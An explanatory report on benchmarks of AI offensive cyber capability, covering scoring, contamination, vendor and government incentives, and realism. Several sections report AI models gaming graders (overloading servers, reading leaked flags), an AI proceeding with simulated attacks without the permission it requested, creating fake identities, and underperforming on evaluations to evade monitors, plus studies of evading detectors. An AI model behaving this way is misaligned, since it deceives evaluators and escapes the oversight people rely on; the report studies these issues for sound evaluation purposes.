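# Flaws in benchmarks of AI offensive cyber capability: realism, gaming and training on test items

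## What offensive cyber benchmarks are and how they produce a score

An offensive cyber benchmark is a fixed set of hacking tasks with a scoring rule. Evaluators use it to compare how well AI models, mostly large language models like those behind chatbots, can break into computer systems. In most of these tests, a program called the harness gives the model tools such as a command line, runs the commands the model writes, returns the results and keeps a record. Researchers call a model working in this loop an agent. The benchmark usually produces one percentage, the pass rate, which is the share of tasks that the scoring program marks as successful, regardless of how the model got that result.

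*Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, a practitioner's survey of the field, divides a hands-on test into four parts. The target is the vulnerable system, which runs in a container, a sealed-off software environment, so that attacks on it harm nobody. The starting information sets the difficulty, since a model that receives a description of the weakness has less to find. The tools are whatever the harness provides. The grader is the program that decides whether the attempt succeeded. Most graders check only the outcome, because an attacker can reach it in many ways and no program could list them all. This makes the tests easy to run and repeat, but a model that takes a shortcut can get the same score as one that breaks in.

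### Five kinds of test

The simplest tests are sets of questions. CyberMetric has about 10,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as cryptography, network security and penetration testing (attacks that a system's owner has authorised). Such tests are quick to run but give little evidence of whether a model can carry out an attack. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, ran several kinds of test and found success rates of about 70% on security knowledge and 20–40% in contests where a model had to attack its opponents' machines while defending its own.

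A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a hacking puzzle from a competition. The organisers hide a string of characters, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable program or an encrypted file, and whoever recovers the string has in principle broken the protection around it. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), the best-known benchmark of this kind, uses 40 challenges from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The challenges cover cryptography, web security, forensics, the exploitation of program errors, reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does) and a miscellaneous category. The benchmark measures a challenge's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it in the original competition, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

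Other benchmarks replace the puzzle with a flaw that once existed in real software. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 such vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. In the main setting, the model receives a written description of the flaw and the source code from before the repair, and it has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The grader feeds that input to two versions of the program, both with checks that force a crash when the program misuses memory. The attempt succeeds if the old version crashes and the repaired one does not. CyberGym has four levels of help, so a score is hard to interpret without its level. At Level 0 the model gets no description, while at Level 3 it gets the description, a record of the crash and the repair itself. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), covers 920 vulnerabilities and requires the model to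 discover the flaw, trigger it and write the repair.

ExploitGym, a set of 898 vulnerabilities described in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, tests whether a model can turn a crash into an attack. The model receives an input that crashes the program, which is where CyberGym's tasks end, and must use it to take control of the program. It proves that it has done so by retrieving a flag. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks on web applications. Its 40 tasks are drawn from CVEs, the entries in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, and all are rated "critical" in severity. The model must bring about any one of eight outcomes, which include reading protected files, altering the database, logging in as the administrator and taking the site offline. A grader in the same container as the application checks for each outcome.

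CVE-Bench has a "one-day" setting, in which the prompt includes the published description of the vulnerability, and a "zero-day" setting, which leaves it out. The second label is loose, because "zero-day" ordinarily means a vulnerability not yet known to the software's maker or the public, and every vulnerability in CVE-Bench was in the catalogue by mid-June 2024. The description is still on the internet, and in the data that developers train later models on, even when the prompt omits it.

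A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model can attempt a multi-step attack, moving from one machine to the next. MHBench has 40 emulated networks of 22 to 50 machines each, ten of them modelled by hand on real incidents, including the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. A trial counts as a success if the model captures at least one critical asset. A second measure is the share of all critical assets that the model captures over repeated trials.

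The last kind of test uses real systems with no planted bug. In *FrontierCyber*, a benchmark from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, the model attacks a real phone, database or network service with its normal defences. It is given a fixed objective, such as reading the owner's contacts, but isn't told where a weakness lies. To pass, it must recover a hidden value that only a successful attack would reveal, so this kind of test is also scored by checking for a string.

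### One attempt, from prompt to score

One of the easier Cybench challenges, MOTP (for "multiple one-time password"), shows how that verdict comes about. The prompt instructs the model to capture the flag on a named server and lists its starting files. The harness puts the model in a container running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security tools. A second container holds the target, a website whose login page requires a username, a password and one-time codes. The model has a copy of the site's source code with a dummy flag in place of the real one, which is only on the target server.

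The source code contains a working username and password, and its routine for checking one-time codes mistakenly accepts a value of the wrong type. A contestant who notices both weaknesses can log in to the live site and read the real flag, whereas the files contain only a dummy flag.

In each round, the model writes a response that contains a command, and the harness runs the command in the container and adds the output to the model's memory for the next round. In the 2024 experiments, Zhang and colleagues allowed 15 rounds and kept only the original prompt and the last three exchanges in the model's memory. The transcript is the record of everything the model wrote and did during the attempt.

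When the model submits an answer, the evaluator compares it with the stored flag and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Cybench's evaluator also gives 1 if the real flag appears in the output of a command, even if the model doesn't submit it. The rest of the transcript doesn't affect the score.

The headline score is the average mark over all tasks. In 2024 the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 7 of 40 challenges, a score of 17.5%. With so few challenges, each one is worth 2.5 percentage points. The scoring rule also affects the result. GPT-4o scored 12.5% with one attempt per challenge and 17.5% when the researchers counted the best of three. They also split the challenges into intermediate questions, such as which file contains the flaw, and gave partial credit for each. By that measure OpenAI's o1-preview scored 46.8%, although it completed only 10% of the challenges unaided.

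Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, ran 39 of the same benchmark's challenges with a command line, a Python tool and a tool for submitting answers. They allowed three submissions per challenge, accepted any answer containing the flag, regardless of case, and averaged three independent runs. GPT-5.5 scored 94.1%. Part of the increase from 17.5% comes from the more generous set-up, so the two scores are not directly comparable. Even so, a score of 94% leaves little room for a better model to score higher. This problem is called saturation, when the best models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them.

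A score also depends on the version of the benchmark. *CyberEvolver* (2026) collects published results on CVE-Bench, which rose from at most 12.5% in March 2025 to 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Both figures come from the original version. Later auditing found faults in how that version judged success, and the benchmark's developers have since corrected the grading and replaced one of the eight attack goals. Reports of a score should therefore give the benchmark version, as well as the number of attempts and the tools.

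### The routes to a correct flag

Comparing two strings establishes that the model produced the flag. It does not establish how, and there are at least six ways:

- The intended exploit. The model finds the weakness, attacks the target and reads the flag. In some cryptography puzzles it can also work the answer out by reasoning from the files it was given.
- Memory. The challenge or its solution was in the data that the developer trained the model on, and the model reproduces the flag. This is training contamination.
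- Lookup. The model finds the flag or a walkthrough on the internet during the test.
- A leaked file. Whoever set up the test left the flag or the solution within the model's reach. Like lookup, this is solution contamination: the model finds the solution during the test.
- A guess. Flags often contain a readable phrase related to the puzzle, and models try their luck.
- A fault in the task. The target gives up its flag without the intended attack.

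Benchmarks that check for an effect on the target are also open to grader gaming, which means satisfying the automatic scorer without doing the intended task. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the US government, found that models had passed CVE-Bench tasks by overloading the server instead of exploiting the particular vulnerability the task called for.

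Evaluators say a model cheats when it reaches the goal by an action outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not it intends to deceive. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it is implemented. The term fits memorization poorly because a model that recalls a flag has broken no rule, but recall damages the score in the same way.

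How common each route is depends on the test and the set-up. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count. The researchers tested six current models on 240 challenges from four CTF benchmarks, including Cybench. The models recovered 1,056 flags, and the researchers traced each one back through its transcript.

| How the flag arrived | Flags |
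|---|---|
| After an attack on the target | about 770 |
| By reasoning alone, which human reviewers confirmed | 115 |
| Exposed by the target or its files, with no attack beforehand | 151 |
| From memory or an outside source | 17 |
| By a guess, from a leak in the run's own text, or unclear | 3 |

Roughly one flag in six had neither an attack nor a sound derivation behind it, and on Cybench alone the share was 31%. Most of these flags came from exposure, which includes leaked files and faulty tasks, and almost none came from guessing. CAISI likewise found no successful guesses on Cybench, although every model it checked tried at least one. The counts are estimates, because language models did most of the labelling. When security researchers re-judged a sample of 92 runs, they agreed with 93.5% of the labels for genuine solves and 86.7% of those for flags without a demonstrated exploit. Milner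 and colleagues concede that on very easy challenges even a human reviewer cannot always tell an exploit from a shortcut.

Two of their cases show that a broken test can lead a model to take a shortcut. In one, DeepSeek V4 Pro needed to download a program but could not reach the host. It searched the local files, found them empty, wrote that the challenge was well known and produced the correct flag from memory. In the other, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target of a Cybench web challenge. It read a write-up containing the flag in the organisers' public code repository. Both runs counted as successes, but neither tested whether the model could carry out the attack, because it had no target to attack.

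Sometimes every pass on a task can come from a shortcut. Robust CBC is the Cybench challenge that took human teams almost 25 hours, and in 2024 no model solved it. In tests by Milner and colleagues, all six models recovered its flag but none executed the intended attack, because the challenge exposed the flag directly. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), a study of 23 Cybench tasks, reports that every baseline pass on Robust CBC and four other tasks came through cheating. The study distinguishes the pass rate from the solve rate, which is the share of tasks passed with no sign of a shortcut in the transcript. The baseline solve rate for these five tasks was zero.

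A score alone does not show how a model passed a task. Evaluators can compare training and publication dates to see whether the model could have memorized the answer, and check the network settings to see whether it could have looked the answer up. They can also inspect the environment's files for leaked answers and the grader's code for faults. The transcript helps identify nearly all of these.

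### What the scores are used for

Developers use these benchmarks to help decide whether and how to release a model. The large AI companies have published safety frameworks that set thresholds of dangerous capability and commit the company to further assessment or stronger safeguards once a model reaches one. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, most thresholds for cyberattacks are reached when a model either gives people with little expertise substantial help with sophisticated attacks or carries out a whole attack without human intervention. Amazon, Anthropic and Meta cite Cybench among their evidence, Anthropic also cites CyberGym, and OpenAI cites CVE-Bench. No score on these tests corresponds directly to a threshold. The Forum advises weighing several evaluations together but concedes that the right combination remains unclear.

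Governments run the tests themselves. CAISI evaluates models from American and Chinese developers, and it uses its own version of CVE-Bench, which mixes some of the public tasks with private ones. A private test is one made up entirely of unpublished items. Hamin and Edelman say the purposes of such evaluations are to track trends in capability and inform decisions about real-world use.

Finally, buyers want to know what a model delivers for its price, so Kassianik and colleagues report the cost per solved challenge on Cybench. GPT-5.5 cost $1.16 per solved challenge, while Claude Opus 4.8 cost $3.18 and solved fewer challenges (76.2%). Claude Fable 5 scored 0% because it refused all 117 attempts. This score shows that a security team cannot use the model for this work as configured, but it does not measure what the model could do without the refusals, which matters to a regulator.

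## Who makes, pays for and reports the tests

Many of the organisations that rely on these scores also help produce them. OpenAI, for example, builds models, writes some of the tests, runs them and uses the results to decide when to release a model and to whom. Anyone judging a score should know who chose the tasks, who paid for the work and what they stood to gain from the result, although such overlaps don't make the score wrong.

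### The makers and their interests

University researchers wrote several of the best-known public tests, including Cybench (Stanford) and CyberGym (University of California, Berkeley). Such tests go out of date quickly. Stanford's AI Index for 2026, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, says that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

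Government institutes both write and run tests. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes results for named models. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% on the institute's expert-level tasks, against 68.6% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The institute acknowledges that its cyber ranges lack some of the defences of real networks. Its American counterpart, CAISI, has less influence. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, calls it a "bit player" in current debates.

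Some companies specialize in testing. Irregular, which made FrontierCyber, works closely with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments. EquiStamp builds tests and evaluates models as a third party. Dreadnode, whose staff wrote *Every Model Cheats*, makes software for running such tests. Security vendors such as Cisco and CrowdStrike also write tests, partly because they sell products that contain AI models and need to know whether those products work.

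The table lists what each party could gain, inferred from that party's position. Evidence of what these organisations have done follows.

| Party | From a high score | From a low score | From a new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers | A reason to write a successor | Proof that the test is hard enough to be useful | Publications and citations |
| Government institutes | Grounds for closer oversight | Grounds for letting a release go ahead | Evidence that doesn't depend on the developer |
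| Evaluation companies | More demand for testing | A satisfied client, if the client wants to release | Contracts |
| Security vendors | Sales, if the model is in their product | An advantage, if the model is a rival's | A comparison on terms they chose |
| AI developers | Prestige and security customers | Fewer safeguards and an earlier release | A way to show progress once older tests saturate |
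| Buyers | A reason to buy | A reason to pay less or look elsewhere | A test closer to their own systems |

Developers have the most at stake, and they have reasons to want both high and low scores. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal. OpenAI based the decision on expert assessments and on public and private benchmarks.

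Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and it planned to open the most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers at first. An incident involving other models accounted for some of the delay. The same scores also serve as advertising to security customers. A reader therefore can't tell from a developer's interests alone which way its score is likely to err.

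### Testing on the developer's terms

Outside evaluators can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side".

Some testers told Axios that they now get far less time with a model before its release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its cap on requests. Cyber tests use a lot of capacity. In Dreadnode's runs on Cybench, an attempt at one challenge took about 3.7 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), so ten attempts at each of 23 challenges would take about 850 million. A tester without that much capacity has to cut attempts, tasks or time per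 task. Fewer attempts and less time can make a model look less capable than it is, and fewer tasks make the score less certain. A low score from a rushed test is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe to release.

Testers themselves report the shortage of time and access. The claim that their dependence on developers also softens what they write is an inference, and there is some evidence against it in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the document in which OpenAI describes the model's testing and risks. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the security vendor Socket, describes the independent evaluations in that card. Astra attempted simulated attacks on the people who maintain open-source software, created fake identities and sometimes asked for permission, then carried on although no human had given it. OpenAI included these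 findings in the card, so outside testers can evidently report bad news and see it published. According to Socket, however, OpenAI left the findings out of the launch announcement.

Some evaluators want access much earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because a model that pursues the wrong goals can do damage during training or internal tests. Sanger reports that six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised in a voluntary accord with President Trump to embed outside experts in their development process, with the power to blow the whistle. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed in December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. The auditor will monitor the safety of models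 in general, which need not include checking how a cyber benchmark score was produced.

### What a hard test costs

The surest way to stop a model from remembering or looking up an answer is to use a vulnerability that nobody has published. Chris Canal, chief executive of EquiStamp, told Axios that his company had received a request for a "hard mode" version of a popular cyber benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, he said, his team would have to buy information about zero-days on the exploit market. One zero-day can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the prices.

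At those prices, a test with 40 tasks, the number in Cybench, would cost $2 million to $4 million before anyone ran a model on it. An item also loses its value if the evaluator reports the flaw to the software's maker, since the maker will then repair it and it will no longer be a zero-day. Keeping the flaw secret to reuse the item leaves everyone who runs the software exposed. Canal's figure is one businessman's estimate, and his company would be the buyer, but even a price several times lower would put such a test beyond most university groups. The likely buyers are governments and the AI developers themselves, who also have the greatest interest in the score.

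One AI company, which Canal didn't name, dismissed the problem and told him that its model could use the open internet as an "exploit finder" and discover new vulnerabilities by itself. This would save the purchase price, but the model would be searching for weaknesses in systems whose owners hadn't agreed to a test.

OpenAI used a cheaper compromise to test Astra. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can develop exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI had "contamination concerns" about the result, so it built an internal set of 20 high-severity vulnerabilities disclosed more recently, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Published vulnerabilities are free, and recent ones are less likely to be in a model's training data, although a model with internet access could still look them up. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which reproduces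 OpenAI's figures, reports that Astra scored 39.0% on the newer set and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%.

The fall from 100% to 39% can't all be attributed to contamination, because the newer vulnerabilities may be harder and 20 items is a small sample. (Since 39% of 20 isn't a whole number, the figure is presumably an average over several runs.) The 39% score is still more informative, because it leaves room to tell models apart. During the evaluation, Astra also unexpectedly discovered two zero-days and used them in an attack. OpenAI is reporting them to the software's maintainers.

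Funding pays for expert testers as well as secret test items. In assessments led by specialists, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer after a web file was opened. It also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system. No set of competition puzzles could have established that Astra could do these things. However, readers have to rely on OpenAI's account, because its announcement does not name the experts or give the number of failed attempts.

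### Vendors that test their own products

In July 2026 Cisco said that it had built an internal benchmark for its new security models because it had no better way to measure what they could do. Amin Karbasi, the company's chief AI scientist, told Axios that there was "a crisis in benchmarking" and that if everybody scores 95% on a test, the companies may be training on it. Both remarks are plausible, but he gave no evidence for the second, and models can also reach 95% by getting better at the task. A company that writes the test for its own product also chooses the tasks, and it may, without any dishonesty, choose the ones it designed the product to do.

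Armadin sells a service in which AI agents continuously attack customers' systems to find weaknesses. David Slater, its co-founder, said that the company's agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, through additional training and human expertise. By the end of 2025 Armadin had concluded that the public benchmarks were "totally saturated" and "useless". Armadin benefits commercially from saying this, because it promotes the agents and dismisses the free tests that a customer might use to compare them with a rival's. The claim would be more informative if Armadin said what the additional training consisted of, since training on material close to the test items would raise the scores without a matching gain on other tasks.

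CrowdStrike, another security vendor, describes the general problem in *Benchmaxxing* (2026), a company post named after the practice of optimising for a test at the expense of the ability it should measure. This happens even to teams that never train on the test items, because each time developers run a public test and adjust their product in response to the result, some information about the test passes into the product. Companies also tend to publish their luckiest runs, which adds to the effect. CrowdStrike objects, too, to counting a task as solved when one attempt in ten succeeds, with no limit on the budget.

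CrowdStrike's remedy is to test privately, on problems close to the customer's own systems, and to add new material regularly. It separates the staff who write its evaluations from those who design its products, so that knowledge of the tests doesn't influence product design. This separation is a safeguard, and buyers can ask any vendor whether it has one. But CrowdStrike's post contains no scores or test items, so outsiders can't check how well the arrangement works. The company also sells security products and benefits if customers distrust public rankings. It has, however, written a public test with Meta, called CyberSOCEval, which covers defenders' work.

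These companies have published too little to show that any of them tilted a test in its own favour. The accusation rests on the vendors' interests and the secrecy of the tests, which are reason enough to ask for a result on somebody else's benchmark as well.

### One task set for training and testing

Developers also need hacking tasks to train models on, and the same tasks can be used for testing. TarantuBench-v2 is a set of 10,000 AI-generated web applications, each with one vulnerability. Its creator says in *Ten Thousand Cyber Labs for Training & Eval* that the applications should help people evaluate new models and train existing ones to hack better. CTF-Dojo, which packages competition challenges for training, also raises the question of how to separate training tasks from test tasks.

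One argument for TarantuBench-v2 is that a program can keep generating new challenges, whereas people can write only a limited number by hand, and these stop being a useful test once they leak into training data. To guard against shortcuts, an application releases its flag only after the model has passed certain stages of the intended attack, and the harness separately compares the model's web requests with the expected route. The creator concedes that neither check proves that the model used the intended technique.

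A TarantuBench score means little if the model has trained on the same labs, and holding some of them back doesn't fully solve the problem. The 10,000 labs cover roughly 2,400 combinations of techniques, or about four labs per combination. If a developer divides them at random, most of the test labs will closely resemble one in the training set. Keeping whole combinations out of training is fairer, and a buyer who sees a score should ask whether the developer did so.

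TarantuBench's creator also acknowledges that the labs are synthetic and don't resemble real attacks, so a model trained mainly on them may learn a version of security specific to the benchmark. He wanted to compare models' scores with their results on other tests, and to check whether training on the labs improves performance elsewhere, but couldn't afford either. Without the first comparison, nobody knows whether models that score well on TarantuBench also do well on any other benchmark.

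He defends the public release because he thinks security tools do more good in the open. He argues that defenders have smaller budgets than strong attackers and need offensive tools to find their own weaknesses. He does not extend this argument to unknown vulnerabilities or the code that exploits them. A commenter on the post accepted that such models have uses but saw no reason to speed up their development, and thought the world would do better with more time to adapt to current capabilities. He and the commenter disagree about whether to publish the labs for training at all. The labs' value as a test depends on how each developer uses them.

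### How developers report their scores

For *Every Model Cheats*, published in July 2026, Dreadnode's researchers read the system cards or technical reports of seven developers whose models they had tested. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI evaluate cyber capability, but none of the four reported auditing those results for cheating. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu reported no cyber benchmarks.

OpenAI published uncorrected benchmark scores for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, as did xAI for Grok 4.20. Google uses its own CTF challenges and discloses no numerical scores, so outsiders have nothing to correct. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported a pass rate near 100% on Cybench and declared the benchmark saturated. In Dreadnode's runs, where models could search the web, 5 of Opus 4.6's 20 passes involved cheating. Anthropic's figure would need less correction if its set-up was more restrictive,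 as it may have been, but the size of the correction is unknown without an audit.

Anthropic's next card, for Claude Opus 4.7, makes the omission harder to explain. For software engineering tests, the company looked for cheating in the transcripts and excluded the affected attempts from the score, but according to Dreadnode it didn't do the same for the cyber results.

Dreadnode has an interest here too, because it makes software for running such tests and gains if developers feel obliged to run them more carefully. But its finding is easy to check because the documents are public. The review covers only what the four companies reported, and a company may have audited its results without saying so. It also doesn't cover cards published since July, such as those for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Readers can check the cyber sections of those cards for a count of excluded attempts or a description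 of how the developer reviewed the transcripts.

OpenAI measured Astra's tendency to cheat in a separate experiment. It took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and placed tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure to see whether the model would attack them instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. This is useful evidence about the model's behaviour, but it doesn't replace an audit of the capability scores. After publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

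Developers do disclose some flaws in their own tests. OpenAI expressed doubts about its perfect ExploitBench score, and its Astra card begins with a dated list of corrections. In September 2026 the company revised Astra's results on a medical benchmark because it had misconfigured the test, and it removed a chart that compared models on a measure of how they reason about being graded. None of the listed corrections concerns a cyber score. The card also reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection when researchers pushed it to evade its monitors. This finding gives readers a reason to be careful with low scores as well as high ones, and OpenAI would probably have left it out if it only wanted to flatter the model.

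Two other reporting practices can mislead buyers. OpenAI's published cyber results for Astra come from a version with Daybreak Blue access, the company's programme for defensive security work. OpenAI states that the default product is configured differently, so customers who buy it shouldn't expect the same performance. OpenAI also warns in the card that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the figures at launch, so a trend pieced together from several cards can mix different versions of one model.

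### The American government's classified benchmark

If developers' own reports are incomplete, a government could test the models itself. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies until 1 August to prepare, among other things, a classified benchmarking process to measure the cyber capability of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides which models cross that threshold, in consultation with other officials.

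The second was a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under the order, the framework cannot be read as a compulsory licence. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Trump withdrew an earlier draft, which had a 90-day review window, over concerns that the delay would hurt American companies competing with China. Like private testers, government testers will thus have a short window and need the developer's consent for access.

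On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline". The official declined to publish it, The Next Web reported, although only the benchmarks and the threshold, not the framework itself, are classified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The government then met companies to discuss the next steps but announced no agreements and didn't disclose how it would evaluate the models, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished.

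The only public evidence that the government met its deadline is its own statement, which mentions the framework but not the benchmarking process. Nobody outside the government, except perhaps the companies concerned, knows whether the NSA has a finished set of tests or whether any model has gone through them.

Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the order but grants that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Classification should also keep the test items out of training data, which is the main benefit of any private test. Hickok objects that the public, most researchers and many of the people who defend critical infrastructure will never learn the results or how the government set the threshold. Grading faults are also harder to find in a classified test. People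 outside the project could find those in CVE-Bench because its code was public, but similar faults in a classified test could go unnoticed for years.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, warns in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA's director both helps to set the standard and judges models against it, with no outside party to catch mistakes. The group proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres have cleared staff and secure premises, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would examine. But they already work under contract for the defence department, which includes the NSA, so they would still rely for funding on the department whose test they were checking.

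## Checking whether the tasks resemble real attacks

An attacker who picks a company as a target often starts with little more than its name. He has to find its machines, work out which of them has a weakness, get in, move on to the systems that hold something valuable and take it, preferably before anyone notices. Most offensive cyber benchmarks test one or two of these stages and supply the rest. Six differences are worth checking:

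- A known bug exists. All 40 applications in CVE-Bench contain a critical vulnerability, so a model that keeps looking is never wasting its time. Real attackers examine many systems that have no weakness they can use.
- The prompt describes the bug or gives its place. At CyberGym's Level 1, the model receives a written description of a flaw that the software's developers have already repaired.
- There is one target. In Cybench's MOTP challenge, the prompt names the server to attack.
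- Nobody defends. No administrator watches the MOTP login page, blocks the model's address or changes the password halfway through.
- Noise costs nothing. CVE-Bench's grader gives as much credit for taking a website offline, which its owner would notice at once, as for quietly reading a protected file.
- Success is a string. FrontierCyber uses real phones and databases, but the model still passes by recovering a hidden value. A criminal would have to go on and copy the data out, or encrypt it and demand a ransom.

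*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 81 papers and concludes that tests built from CTF challenges may systematically overestimate how well models would do in real attacks. It attributes this to isolated targets, guaranteed vulnerabilities and the absence of defences. This is plausible, but the evidence on how much each difference matters is uneven, and much of it comes from models that newer ones outperform.

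### When the prompt describes the bug

CyberGym gives the model only the source code at Level 0, then adds a description of the flaw at Level 1, the crash record at Level 2 and the repair at Level 3. This help is sometimes realistic. Developers publish descriptions of flaws when they release repairs, and many system owners take weeks or months to install the repairs. An attacker who reads a description and targets those systems in the meantime is in much the same position as a model at Level 1. Attackers also study repairs to work out what was wrong, as a model can at Level 3. But a Level 1 score isn't evidence that a model can discover unknown flaws. Even Level 0 doesn't fully test that ability, because the model is given a program that is already known to contain a bug.

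Giving a model the published description of a vulnerability can make a large difference. In a 2024 experiment cited by He and colleagues, GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 known vulnerabilities (87%) when it had the description and one (7%) when it did not. The sample is small and GPT-4 is now an old model, but the comparison is clean because only the description changed.

The survey's other example is harder to interpret. The success rate on CyberGym-E2E was 7.6% when a model had to find a flaw, trigger it and repair it, and 82.3% when it only had to write the repair. He and colleagues conclude that discovery is the main bottleneck. They may well be right, but the full task also requires the model to trigger the flaw, and failure at any stage counts as failure overall, so discovery may not account for the whole gap.

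The date of such figures also matters. The survey covers papers up to June 2026 and concludes that current agents exploit fewer than 15% of real vulnerabilities, even when given a description of them. That fits the first results on CVE-Bench, where the best agent reached 12.5%, but not GPT-4's 87% in the 2024 experiment or the 17.9% that the survey reports for the best agent at CyberGym's Level 1. The conclusion is also out of date, because GPT-5.3-Codex had a published score of 90% on CVE-Bench by February 2026. The faulty grading in that version of the benchmark is unlikely to explain a gap of 75 points.

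### Several machines and a firewall

*PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls the guarantee that a target is vulnerable a "presumption of guilt". Its 32 tasks remove the usual simplifications in turn. In 17 tasks, the model faces one vulnerable machine. In seven, it faces several machines and isn't told how many are vulnerable; some of these tasks include fully patched copies of ordinary software, such as WordPress, as decoys. In another five, the model can reach some machines only by breaking into others first. The last three put a web application firewall, a program that blocks requests resembling attacks, in front of a vulnerable website.

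The researchers gave seven models up to five attempts at each task and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best overall. Out of a maximum of 1, it scored 0.41 on single machines, 0.26 on the mixed networks, 0.27 on the chained ones and 0 against the firewalls. Several models could exploit one particular vulnerability on a machine by itself, but none could when the same machine was placed among others. On the chained networks, models often broke into the outermost server but got no further.

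All seven models scored zero on the firewall tasks, which He and colleagues cite as evidence of the gap between benchmarks and real attacks. The result is weaker evidence than it appears, partly because there were only three such tasks. Each used the latest stable version of a widely used firewall with no publicly known vulnerability, so the model had to find a new way past it. The models were also older or smaller ones, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, failed every task in the benchmark, with or without a firewall.

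In October 2025, Liu and colleagues inferred that the models of the time "do not yet pose a generalized cyber offense threat". That inference doesn't extend to the models of 2026. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, for instance, has since found and combined previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser. A browser's protections differ from a firewall's, so somebody would have to run the three tasks again to know whether Astra would pass them.

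The firewall tasks are also unrealistic in a way that makes the model's job harder. A human intruder who meets a good firewall can look for another machine without one, or trick an employee into giving up a password. These tasks had only one website, and the only way to the flag was through its firewall.

### Avoiding detection

Some defences watch the programs running inside a system and raise an alarm when one behaves suspiciously. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could work without setting off such an alarm. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, asked their company's Gemini 2.0 Flash to search a large file system for a flag and to encrypt one, as ransomware does.

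| Job and detector | Success when the model could see how the detector worked | Success when it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with a monitor of running processes | 50% | 5% |
| Encryption, with a monitor of running processes | 44% | 10% |
| Search, with the security product Wazuh | 10% | 10% |

Seeing how the detector worked helped a great deal against the process monitor but not at all against Wazuh. Attackers rarely have a full description of a victim's monitoring, though they may guess correctly that it includes a popular product and practise on their own copy. The successes that Rodriguez and colleagues list don't include runs of the same tasks without a detector, so the figures don't show how much detection itself lowers a score. They do show that the label "with defences" can mean very different things on a benchmark.

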